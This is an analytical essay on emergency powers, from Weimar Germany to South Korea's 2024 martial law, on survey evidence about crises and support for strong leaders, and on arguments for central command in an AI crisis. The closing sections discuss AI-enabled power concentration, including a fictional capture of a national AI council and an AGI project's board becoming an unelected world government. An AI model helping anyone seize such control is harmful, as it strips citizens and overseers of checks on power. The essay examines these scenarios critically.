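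Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president rule by emergency measures and suspend certain basic rights when public order was in serious danger. He had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, which could cancel any measure. But another article let him dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 it cancelled a budget decree, so President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the budget again while there was no parliament to cancel it. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. Germans had grown used to government by decree before Hitler took office. By 1932 the Reichstag was passing only five laws a year, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

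Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. After a fire at the Reichstag the next month, President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended civil liberties "until further notice", and the police used it to arrest Communist deputies. In March, with stormtroopers in and around the chamber, the remaining deputies passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but by then the Reichstag had no opposition members. It renewed the act twice, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

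The constitution was flawed because it let the same man declare an emergency and dismiss the body that could cancel it. It would be odd to blame emergencies in general for a flaw in one constitution, although Schmitt's supporters can point out that the man who decided on the exception did turn out to be the sovereign.

Britain gave its government powers almost as broad. The emergency act of August 1939 was to lapse after a year unless both Houses of Parliament asked to extend it. In May 1940 Parliament passed a second act, in a single day, that let ministers direct any person or property for the war effort. Voigt uses similar cases to question whether legislatures are too slow for emergencies. One is the PATRIOT Act, more than 300 pages long, which the US Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. That was quick for Congress, but it would be too slow for a country whose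 banks have stopped operating.

British ministers also locked up well over a thousand people without trial, and in 1941 the country's highest court declined to examine the home secretary's reasons, as Posner and Vermeule would have predicted. But Parliament kept meeting and could still remove the prime minister. Churchill had become prime minister only because MPs had turned against Neville Chamberlain, and in July 1942 he faced a censure motion himself, which he defeated by 475 votes to 25.

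During the war, MPs postponed the general election a year at a time. In May 1945 Churchill wanted to keep his coalition together until Japan was beaten, but the Labour Party refused, and voters removed him that summer. Many of the wartime emergency controls stayed in force after he left office, and food rationing lasted until 1954.

India's emergency began with a threat to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's hold on office. On 12 June 1975 a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. On 25 June the president declared an Emergency at her request, citing internal disturbance. Most of her cabinet learned of it the next morning. Once parliament had approved the declaration, the constitution required no further votes to keep it in force.

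The government detained about 110,000 people without trial, censored the press and postponed the election due in 1976. It amended the constitution to stop judges from reviewing the Emergency, and the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their detention while the Emergency was in force. In January 1977, Gandhi called an election. She lost it, along with her own seat, and the Emergency ended in March.

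Historians still argue about why Indira Gandhi called the 1977 election. She may have expected to win, and a censored press was unlikely to warn her that she might lose. Voters restrained her when judges did not, but only because she gave them the chance. Parliament could lawfully have put the election off again, so India does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that voters will restrain a leader if the courts fail to. Her successors changed the constitution so that an emergency needs a fresh parliamentary vote every six months and the lower house can end one by a simple majority.

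South Korea's legislature used its power to end martial law in December 2024. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, he sent soldiers to take over the Assembly, but 190 members got inside and voted within hours to end it. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a comparison of five countries for the Israel Democracy Institute, credits the crowds, the parliamentary staff and some hesitation in the security forces. The law mattered because all these people knew from it what would count as the end of martial law. But the vote might never have taken place if the soldiers had been more willing to obey.

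### How often do emergencies go wrong?

Emergencies are common, so these famous cases are a poor guide to how they usually turn out. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, during the pandemic, 99 countries were under one at the same time.

Most states of emergency do not end democracy. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied how quickly countries regained their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never have fully recovered. Most declarations were also lawful. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classed 115 of 853, about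 one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments were more likely to break them after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, so requiring an extra vote does not guarantee more control. The requirement may give governments one more rule to break, or it may prompt an impatient leader to ignore the procedure altogether.

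The figure that critics of emergency powers cite most comes from Lührmann and Rooney (2020). *Autocratization by Decree* used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A 2019 version, covering the same number of democracies and the same years, put the figure at 59%, so the size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis. Both figures are relative risks. If a democracy hypothetically had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, which is serious, though most democracies still would not erode.

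Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used natural disasters, which governments do not cause, to examine whether extra executive powers help in an emergency. They scored constitutions by how easily the executive could declare an emergency and by what powers it gained, such as suspending rights, censoring the press or dissolving parliament. They then compared deaths from disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the executive stood to gain more powers. By their main estimate, a country one standard deviation higher on the scale of powers gained would have about 16% more deaths.

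They think the most likely reason is that some governments use a disaster to gain power instead of organising the rescue. They may be right, but the link was no stronger in years when a government had declared an emergency, which is when one would expect such abuse. The estimates for those years are imprecise, and countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. Still, the study does not support the idea that sweeping powers save lives. Outside the mostly rich countries of the OECD, however, it found that presidential democracies lost fewer people than parliamentary ones, which fits Hamilton's view.

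During the pandemic, governments in half the world used emergency powers at once, and researchers disagree about the damage. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *This Time is Different?*, found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, the Economist Intelligence Unit's average democracy score fell from 5.37 to 5.28 out of 10 in 2021, its lowest level since the index began in 2006. But *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* concludes from another set of ratings that the pandemic had little effect on a global decline that was already under way, and that it mainly deepened existing weaknesses. Researchers disagree partly over what to count, because a lockdown restricts liberty while it lasts even if the government doesn't interfere with the courts or the next election.

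Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk of them. *COVID-19 and democracy* reviews research that found less risk of backsliding where the rule of law was stronger. Both findings can be true, since a government may act unlawfully in a panic and then give the powers back because it never meant to keep them.

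### Does the emergency cause the decline?

A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency. If such leaders declare more emergencies than others do, emergencies and democratic decline will occur together even if the emergencies themselves do no harm. A war or an economic collapse could also cause both. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison cannot fully separate these explanations. An earlier version of their paper likened an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

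Turkey's democracy was already declining when President Erdoğan declared an emergency after the failed coup of 2016. By 2014, the government had gained much more control over the judiciary. But under the emergency, Erdoğan dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that gave the presidency far more power, and he probably could not have done all that so quickly without it. In Hungary, Dagan and Benvenisty found that Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the emergency rules early on, then governed under one emergency after another from 2015. They chose five countries where democracy had already declined, so their study can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often an emergency leads to decline.

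Emergency powers may even help to create crises. Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, covers democracies since 1816. To better identify cause and effect, he used the level of detail in a country's constitution to predict the strength of its emergency powers, assuming that this detail does not otherwise affect the risk of conflict. He found that stronger powers give leaders an incentive to stir up conflict with other countries. The assumption is debatable, but the result is a reason to worry about the powers themselves as well as about who holds them.

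On balance, an emergency seems to speed up democratic backsliding more than it causes it. A leader who means to give emergency powers back usually can, but one who doesn't can use them to take control much faster. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind of leader a country has, and he may change his mind once in office. The rules therefore have to work for both, but *Permanent Emergency* criticizes constitutions for covering how emergencies start far more fully than how they end.

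Voigt describes one remedy, which the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman calls a supermajoritarian escalator. The longer an emergency lasts, the larger the majority that parliament needs to extend it. A coordinator who was making progress could probably win the early votes, but he would eventually need the consent of people who had never supported him. The escalator would not have protected Germany in 1933, because the government could arrest the deputies who would have voted no.

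## Whether crises make people want a strong leader

Deputies who have to keep voting on the coordinator's powers will pay attention to what voters want. If the payments crisis left most of the public wanting the coordinator to stay permanently, few parliaments would resist for long. The research supports a narrower claim than the one people often make, that frightened citizens look for a strongman. "Wanting a strong leader" can mean three different things, and pollsters measure them with different questions.

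| Attitude | Typical survey question |
|---|---|
| Approving of the leader in office | Do you approve of the way the president is handling the job? |
| Accepting fewer rights for a time | Are you willing to give up rights and freedoms during a crisis like this one? |
| Preferring a leader without checks | Would a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections be a good way to govern? |

Many people would answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. During the payments crisis, a shopkeeper might think the prime minister is coping well and accept a limit on cash withdrawals, yet be horrified at the idea of doing without parliament. Only the third question measures demand for one-person rule. The first two still matter because a popular leader whose citizens tolerate emergency restrictions can gather powers that nobody meant to give him permanently.

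### Approval jumps and then fades

When a leader's popularity rises suddenly during a crisis, political scientists call it a rally. In the most famous one, George W. Bush's job approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 2001 to 90% two weeks later. Within about two years it was back near 50%.

Rallies in public support during a crisis tend to help whoever is in office, strongman or not. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) compared western Europeans who answered a survey just before their country's lockdown began with others who answered just after. The later group was more likely to back the party of the prime minister or president, trusted the government more and was more satisfied with democracy. This counts against the view that fear turns people against the system.

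The pandemic even hurt some leaders who had promised to break with the usual politics. *The Great Reset* (Foa, Romero-Vidal and colleagues, 2022) found that populist leaders lost about ten percentage points of approval on average between the spring of 2020 and the end of 2021. Other leaders ended up roughly where they had been before the pandemic. Not every populist is a strongman, but the result suggests that voters judged these leaders partly on how they handled the emergency.

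A short rally can still do lasting damage, because a leader who wants new powers needs only enough popularity to get them through the legislature. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act while Bush's approval was close to its peak.

### Giving up rights for a while

The largest study of what people will give up in a crisis, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries during the pandemic. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during "a crisis like the current one" to protect the health of society. Any answer above 5 counted as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77% were willing on average, ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China.

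Alsan and colleagues first tested whether fear was the cause by using differences in COVID deaths between regions and from week to week. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in worry about health raised people's willingness to give up their own rights by 10.5 percentage points and their willingness to let the government control the media by 17.4 points.

They also ran an experiment within a survey of 13,352 people in seven countries. In every country except China, they showed a random half of the respondents how fast the virus could spread and what overwhelmed hospitals looked like. The extra worry made people an estimated 16 points more willing to sacrifice their own rights and 13.8 points more likely to support relaxing democratic rights and procedures. It also made them more willing to download a contact-tracing app.

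These are large effects, and Alsan and colleagues conclude that crises may strengthen autocratic regimes by making citizens more tolerant of limits on their freedom. But the question about suspending democratic procedures covered only the crisis itself, and their weekly surveys ended in January 2021. A longer study in Spain gives a better idea of what happens afterwards.

Amat, Arenas and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemics meet democracy*, surveyed Spaniards eight times between January 2020 and January 2024, with between 773 and 2,198 people each time. From March 2020, they ran an experiment that asked each respondent about one threat, chosen at random from the coronavirus, climate change and international terrorism. The questions included whether the country needed to unite around a strong leader to deal with the threat, and whether drastic measures were needed even if they limited individual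 freedom. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 0 to 10, calculated from their published estimates.

| Statement and threat | March 2020 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unite around a strong leader: coronavirus | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Unite around a strong leader: climate change | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Unite around a strong leader: terrorism | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Drastic measures: coronavirus | 8.2 | 4.5 |
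| Drastic measures: climate change | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Drastic measures: terrorism | 5.5 | 4.8 |

In March 2020, Spaniards were much more willing to give up freedom to fight the virus than to fight the other two threats. By 2024 they were slightly less willing. Support for drastic measures against the virus had already dropped 1.8 points by June 2020, after the government relaxed the strict lockdown. Support for a strong leader fell more slowly.

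The Spanish experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about strongmen. It began after the pandemic had arrived, so nobody knows how the participants would have answered in 2019. The question about a strong leader also doesn't mention parliament or elections, so someone who only wanted the opposition to stop arguing and back the prime minister could have given it a high score.

In Spain, a stronger preference for expertise did last. Amat and colleagues had asked people about experts in January 2020, before the outbreak, and followed the same people over time. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average preference for technical over political decision-making rose from 4.8 to 5.1 in March 2020 and was still about 5.0 four years later. The share who ranked ability as a politician's most important quality rose from about 15% to 22% and was still 21% at the end. The share who put honesty first fell from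 55% to 45%, then recovered only to 48%.

This is good news for the minister who wants a coordinator, since these people came to prefer someone close to a competent specialist with one job. But they also came to value honesty less, and voters who care less about honesty may tolerate more abuse if the coordinator gets the payments working.

Fear can make people want more or less government control, depending on what they are afraid of. Lall and Vilalta found that Spaniards anxious about their health favoured parties that wanted strict lockdowns, while those anxious about the economy preferred parties that opposed them. In the payments crisis, people afraid of another attack might want the coordinator to shut down more networks, while people afraid for their businesses might want him removed.

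What people know about other countries can also affect how much freedom they will give up in a crisis. For *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues ran an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. They told some of the participants how China and South Korea had restricted civil liberties to contain the virus. Those participants became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run. A public that has heard how other emergencies went may therefore be harder to persuade to accept such restrictions.

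### Who wants a leader without parliament or courts?

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports 2023 survey results from 24 countries on support for a system in which a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Of the systems it covers, this is the closest to one-person rule. In the median country, 26% called it a good way to govern. Majorities rejected it in all but five countries, though two-thirds of Indians and about half of Indonesians approved. So did at least a quarter of people in Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

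The quarter of the public who approved of a strong leader may include people who don't want to give up democracy. Respondents could approve of several systems at once, and in the median country 77% approved of representative democracy. In India roughly eight in ten approved of rule by experts, so more than four in ten must have approved of both experts and a strong leader, even though the two could hardly both have the final say.

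Pew Research Center had asked the same question in 2017, so the two surveys fall on either side of the worst of the pandemic. Support for a strong leader rose in eight of the 22 countries with earlier figures, fell in four and did not clearly change in the other ten. If crises reliably made people want strongmen, the pandemic, one of the worst in decades, should have had a more consistent effect. But support for rule by experts rose in most of the countries, much as it did in Spain. This is only a rough test, because much else happened in those six years.

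The two attitudes are also more common in different groups. People with lower incomes were more open to a leader without checks in 11 of the countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, and people with less education were more open to one in 15. But Alsan and colleagues found that, in every country they surveyed, people with less income or education were less willing to give up rights during the pandemic. Poorer people may have fewer other ways to protect themselves if the government keeps the powers it gains. The surveys covered different countries and years, but opposite patterns would be strange if both questions measured the same appetite for authority.

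Some support for strong leaders depends on who the leader is. The AmericasBarometer survey asks Americans about having a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". According to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026), support rose slightly between 2021 and 2023 among voters of the president's party and fell among voters of the other party. By 2025, after the presidency had changed parties, support had risen among voters of the new president's party. Many of these people probably wanted their own side to get its way and would be alarmed if the other side had the same powers.

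RBC-Ukraine's *Europe’s drift toward dictatorship, experts explain dangers* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey of five European countries in which 22% of respondents said dictatorship was better than democracy under certain circumstances. About a quarter were willing to give a strong leader extraordinary powers even if that limited democratic procedures.

But people can also become more satisfied with democracy after a leader overreaches. Pew Research Center found that the share of South Koreans satisfied with how their democracy was working rose from 28% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. Between the two surveys, the country held an early election after the impeachment of President Yoon, who had declared martial law. His removal may not explain all of the change, since satisfaction also rose from 24% to 44% in Japan, where nothing similar had happened.

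### How people vote after bank failures and automation

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) found in *Going to extremes* that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average after financial crises. They studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies since 1870, along with over 100 financial crises, and measured the effect over five years, according to their VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*.

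The 30% is a relative increase, so a far-right party with 10% of the vote would rise to 13%. That could decide who forms a government, but most voters would still choose other parties. People who vote for a far-right party also don't necessarily oppose parliament. Funke and colleagues think voters are drawn to rhetoric that blames minorities or foreigners, and someone can want less immigration and still support elections.

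They found no such effect after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that were not financial. One explanation is that voters see a recession as bad luck but a banking crisis as somebody's fault. If so, the political effect of an AI shock would depend on what kind of shock it was. If payments stopped for a weekend because the banks relied on broken cryptography, that would look a lot like a banking crisis, while a gradual decline in hiring would look more like a recession.

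Research on industrial robots is more relevant to AI. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in parts of the United States that were more exposed to robots, even after they allowed for trade and offshoring. They calculated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure had not increased in the preceding years. He won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small shift in votes could have changed the result.

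Studies that compare places cannot show whether displaced workers changed their votes or their neighbours did. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore studied individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, and how easily machines could do those jobs. They did not rely on current jobs because a man who lost his factory job to a robot may now drive a van and look safe from automation. People with higher estimated exposure to automation were more likely to support the radical right.

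Losing a job can also push people towards the welfare state, and they may want unemployment benefits long before they want a different system of government. Margalit's *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013) followed the same Americans through the Great Recession, from 2007 to 2011. Those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, and the change was largest among Republicans. It mostly disappeared as they found work again.

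Workers may not connect their troubles with machines. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) reports three survey experiments in which American workers read about how automation was affecting jobs. They came to believe that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. The experiments may understate how people would react now, because they are several years old and reading about a threat is much milder than losing a job to it.

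### How large could the shock from AI be?

The United States now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes the figure from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, so the gap is between 4% and 5% of the expected total. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

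Nobody yet knows how much of this is due to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, according to the report. The best evidence against AI as the main cause is an analysis of 650 million hiring records in four advanced economies, which tied the fall in the share of early-career hires more closely to remote work than to AI (University of Warwick, 2026). The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because they affect largely the same office jobs.

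Other evidence points towards AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The Burning Glass report found that the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the whole economy.

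The cause matters politically because voters need somebody to blame. The missing workers "aren't being laid off", in the report's words, because companies never hired them. When a factory closes, hundreds of people lose their jobs on the same day and know why, but a graduate who gets no interviews can't tell whether the reason is AI, interest rates or her CV. Such slow damage may make people unhappy for years without producing the sudden demand for action that follows a bank failure.

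Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI threatens office workers and graduates, who in many countries are less attracted to a leader without checks on their power. They might, however, be more willing to accept emergency limits on rights, if the pattern Alsan and colleagues found during the pandemic also holds for economic fears. A graduate who has spent three years looking for work also may not keep the political views that usually go with a degree.

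Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, fears that unemployment could become high enough to destabilise American democracy, according to her interview in *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The group's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Raimondo could be right, but her group's figures describe jobs and don't measure whether people without them want a different form of government.

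None of the studies described here tested whether fear of AI, or losing work to it, makes people want a leader free of parliament and elections. The claim that it will relies on comparisons with bank failures, robots and a virus, and the evidence from these is mixed. Researchers could test the claim directly without much difficulty by repeating the Spanish experiment with an AI attack on the banks as one of the threats. They could ask about a leader who "does not have to bother with Congress and elections", as Alsan and colleagues did, instead of one to unite around. They would need to ask before the attack and again a year after payments had resumed, to see whether people who had wanted such a leader still did.

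## Why an AI crisis might seem to need central command

People can want a crisis leader without being frightened and without liking strongmen. The minister could argue for the coordinator quite calmly, from five claims about AI:

1. AI attacks and accidents move faster than legislatures.
2. The facts are secret or technical, so few people can judge them.
3. Competition pushes AI developers to cut safety, and one authority could stop that.
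4. Dangerous capabilities are safest in few hands.
5. Rivals abroad will not wait.

All five are at least partly true, and together they make a good case for letting somebody act fast and keep secrets. But that could be a regulator or a small cabinet, so these points are not enough to justify having one ruler.

### A crisis that outruns parliament

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It imagines the past century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through a century of normal change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would fall behind too, because many keep fixed schedules.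 The US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed the country's first COVID vaccine.

The best objection comes from the same crisis. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". On the first day, most of the president's advisers favoured bombing the missile sites. The United States already had a single decision-maker in 1962, and he used the extra days to hear from people who disagreed with one another.

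A president, like a parliament, is too slow to respond to an attack that lasts milliseconds. Only software can respond in time, by following instructions that parliament can help write beforehand. A year before the payments crisis, for instance, parliament could have passed a law letting the central bank disconnect a compromised network for 72 hours. Speed is a good reason to appoint a coordinator mainly when nobody foresaw the crisis and it lasts for days or weeks.

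### Secrets and expertise

During the payments crisis, the coordinator could not tell the public how the attacker forged the banks' signatures, because other criminals would copy the method. Few members of parliament could follow the explanation anyway.

Secrecy limits how many people can know, but a small group can still share a decision. US law lets the president confine notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress. Technical difficulty doesn't favour one person either, since a coordinator who is not a cryptographer relies on advisers as much as a committee does.

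Secrecy also hides mistakes. If the coordinator decides what to classify, he controls the evidence that parliament would need in order to dismiss him.

### One authority to stop the race

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems, but it concedes that some forms of concentration could reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to skimp on safety. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it much harder to use AI to make a bioweapon. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear.

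The guide gives three replies. First, governments could manage these risks in other ways, such as regulation, international agreements and better technical methods for controlling AI. Second, the struggle to become the only power might be more dangerous than the world that followed it, because companies and states would take bigger gambles if they expected the losers to lose everything. Third, some safeguards reduce both kinds of danger. For example, an audit that checks whether anyone has tampered with a model's goals protects against both a rogue AI and a rogue executive. 80,000 Hours still thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

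The reply about gambles seems the most persuasive. Peace between great powers would come only after one country had won, and its rivals will probably resist that. The reply about regulation is weaker than it sounds, because a regulator also needs the power to stop a company. If six developers are racing, somebody has to be able to order all six to slow down.

But a single authority can still have limits. A food-safety agency can close a factory, but the owner can appeal to a court, and parliament can abolish the agency. Even a limited authority moves some power from companies to officials. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for someone in government to do so.

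### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for keeping dangerous technology in few hands in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known that in advance. If people had been able to make them at home from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks civilisation might not have survived.

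Bostrom's hypothesis is that further technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a black ball. The remedies he considers include extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. In one thought experiment, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems alert human monitors to anything suspicious. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that such surveillance could serve a tyrant.

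An AI model that could design a pathogen for anyone who asked would be a plausible black ball. But the argument for restricting dangerous systems to a few people does not justify restricting them to one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each person who holds a dangerous system has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others.

| Who can use the system? | Chance of misuse in a year |
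|---|---|
| Any of 100 holders | 63% |
| Any of 5 holders | 5% |
| 1 holder | 1% |
| 5 holders, if at least 3 agree | 0.001% |

Reducing the number of key holders helps a lot, but requiring several of them to agree helps far more, making misuse about a thousand times less likely than with a single holder. In practice the five holders would not be independent, because they might share an ideology or a boss who can threaten them. Requiring several keys would also slow down legitimate uses, which could be harmful during an attack. Even so, someone who takes Bostrom seriously should worry about a ruler who holds the only key.

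### Rivals abroad and the cost of openness

If a rival state will build a powerful AI system anyway, a democracy that stops to debate may come second. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in a Nepali Times column that he fears transparency, pluralism and checks and balances could become liabilities.

Two decades ago, Bremmer drew a J-shaped curve to show how a country's stability depends on its openness. Consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed and mature democracies because they are open, while countries in between are at the bottom of the J, where they are most likely to break down under stress. Bremmer thinks the early internet favoured open countries by giving citizens more information, and that surveillance and huge data sets later favoured closed ones. AI might at first make both the most open and the most closed societies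 more fragile. Then, as a few governments and companies gain control of the best models, it could reverse the curve and make closed systems the stable ones.

Bremmer presents this as a possibility and offers no measurements. His curve also concerns which governments survive, not how well they govern. He doesn't want democracies to close themselves. He hopes instead that open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, will win, and mentions Taiwanese engineers and activists who are building a model on DeepSeek, a Chinese system. He admits that open-source AI could also help malicious users. His remedy conflicts with Bostrom's argument because spreading powerful AI widely would make it easier for a terrorist to obtain, even though it would also be harder for a dictator to control.

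The claim about rivals also sets no end date. A disruption to bank payments is visibly over once payments resume, but nobody will announce that a foreign rival has stopped competing, so a coordinator whose mandate lasted as long as the race might hold it for life.

### How an AI emergency could widen a president's power

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could strengthen the US presidency. One is emergency power, and the other four involve law enforcement, propaganda, secret military systems and control over officials. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the US Justice Department.

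US presidents claim some emergency powers directly from Article II of the Constitution, as Abraham Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money without authorisation. Congress has granted others by statute, such as the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law that Franklin Roosevelt used to close every bank in the country in March 1933.

In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or the water supply. Within hours, the president invokes Article II and two statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him control many transactions involving foreign interests once he declares an emergency, and the Defense Production Act lets him direct private industry to meet national needs. AI systems begin monitoring all network traffic, screening financial transactions and checking that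 companies running critical infrastructure comply. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the next emergency expands it.

He gives three reasons why the US system permits this. The president can act before Congress reacts, classification hides the details, and courts usually defer to a president who invokes national security. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade, the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the travel bans of Donald Trump's first term. Judges know less about a threat than the president does, and few want to be responsible for blocking an order that might have prevented an attack.

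Courts do sometimes rule against the president. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, and after 2001 it let detainees at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention. When Rozenshtein gave his lecture in October 2025, President Trump was using the economic powers act to impose tariffs. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise them. But that ruling came many months after the tariffs began, and one that slow would come long after a 48-hour crisis had ended.

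Rozenshtein thinks the main limit on emergency powers has been that emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI could remove that limit by giving attackers better tools and keeping the threat permanently high. He adds that presidents could also treat the AI race with China as a permanent emergency, and that their own AI systems might soon judge what counts as an emergency.

His history is slightly oversimplified. He also counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States, so permanent emergencies are older than AI. But presidents have mostly used them to impose sanctions on foreigners, which few Americans notice, whereas a system that screened every payment would affect everyone.

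Officials have little reason to switch such a system off. One who ends the monitoring a week before the next attack will probably lose his job, but he risks very little by leaving it running for ten years without a good reason. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Under Ackerman's escalator, the president would instead need a growing majority in Congress to extend the emergency.

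### Should there be a single AI project?

If racing to build AI is dangerous and it is safer for only a few groups to control the technology, a government could merge its leading AI companies into one national project, or form a single Western project with its allies. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

A merger would let researchers who now compete share what they learn about safety. If the merged project had a lead over foreign rivals, it could use some of that lead for testing without the risk of a domestic competitor overtaking it. Security would also be simpler, because intelligence agencies could guard one set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, instead of half a dozen.

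The disadvantage is that one failure could ruin everything. A spy who got into the project would have access to the country's best work. If its researchers relied on a faulty safety test, no competing laboratory would be running a different test that might expose the fault. And if one person gained control of the project, nobody else in the country would have comparable AI to resist with. It is also uncertain how much racing would remain, since a giant national project might frighten other countries into moving faster.

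80,000 Hours tells a fictional story about how such a project might go wrong. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government fears China, so it puts all US AI development under Project Fortress, a secret council of officials and executives. Apex holds only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives get their way on every major decision, though they never seized power.

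The story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. But it describes a failure that is easy to miss, in which Apex could steer the council without a majority of the seats because the other members relied on its systems for their understanding of the world.

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) whether an AI project could end up governing more than one country. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match skilled people across most intellectual work. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the first AGI will follow, and the project's governing board is the obvious candidate. If the AGI then helped to build much more capable systems very quickly, the board could soon control technology able to disarm other countries' armies and stop anyone else from catching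 up. Unless others intervened in time, the board would become an unelected world government.

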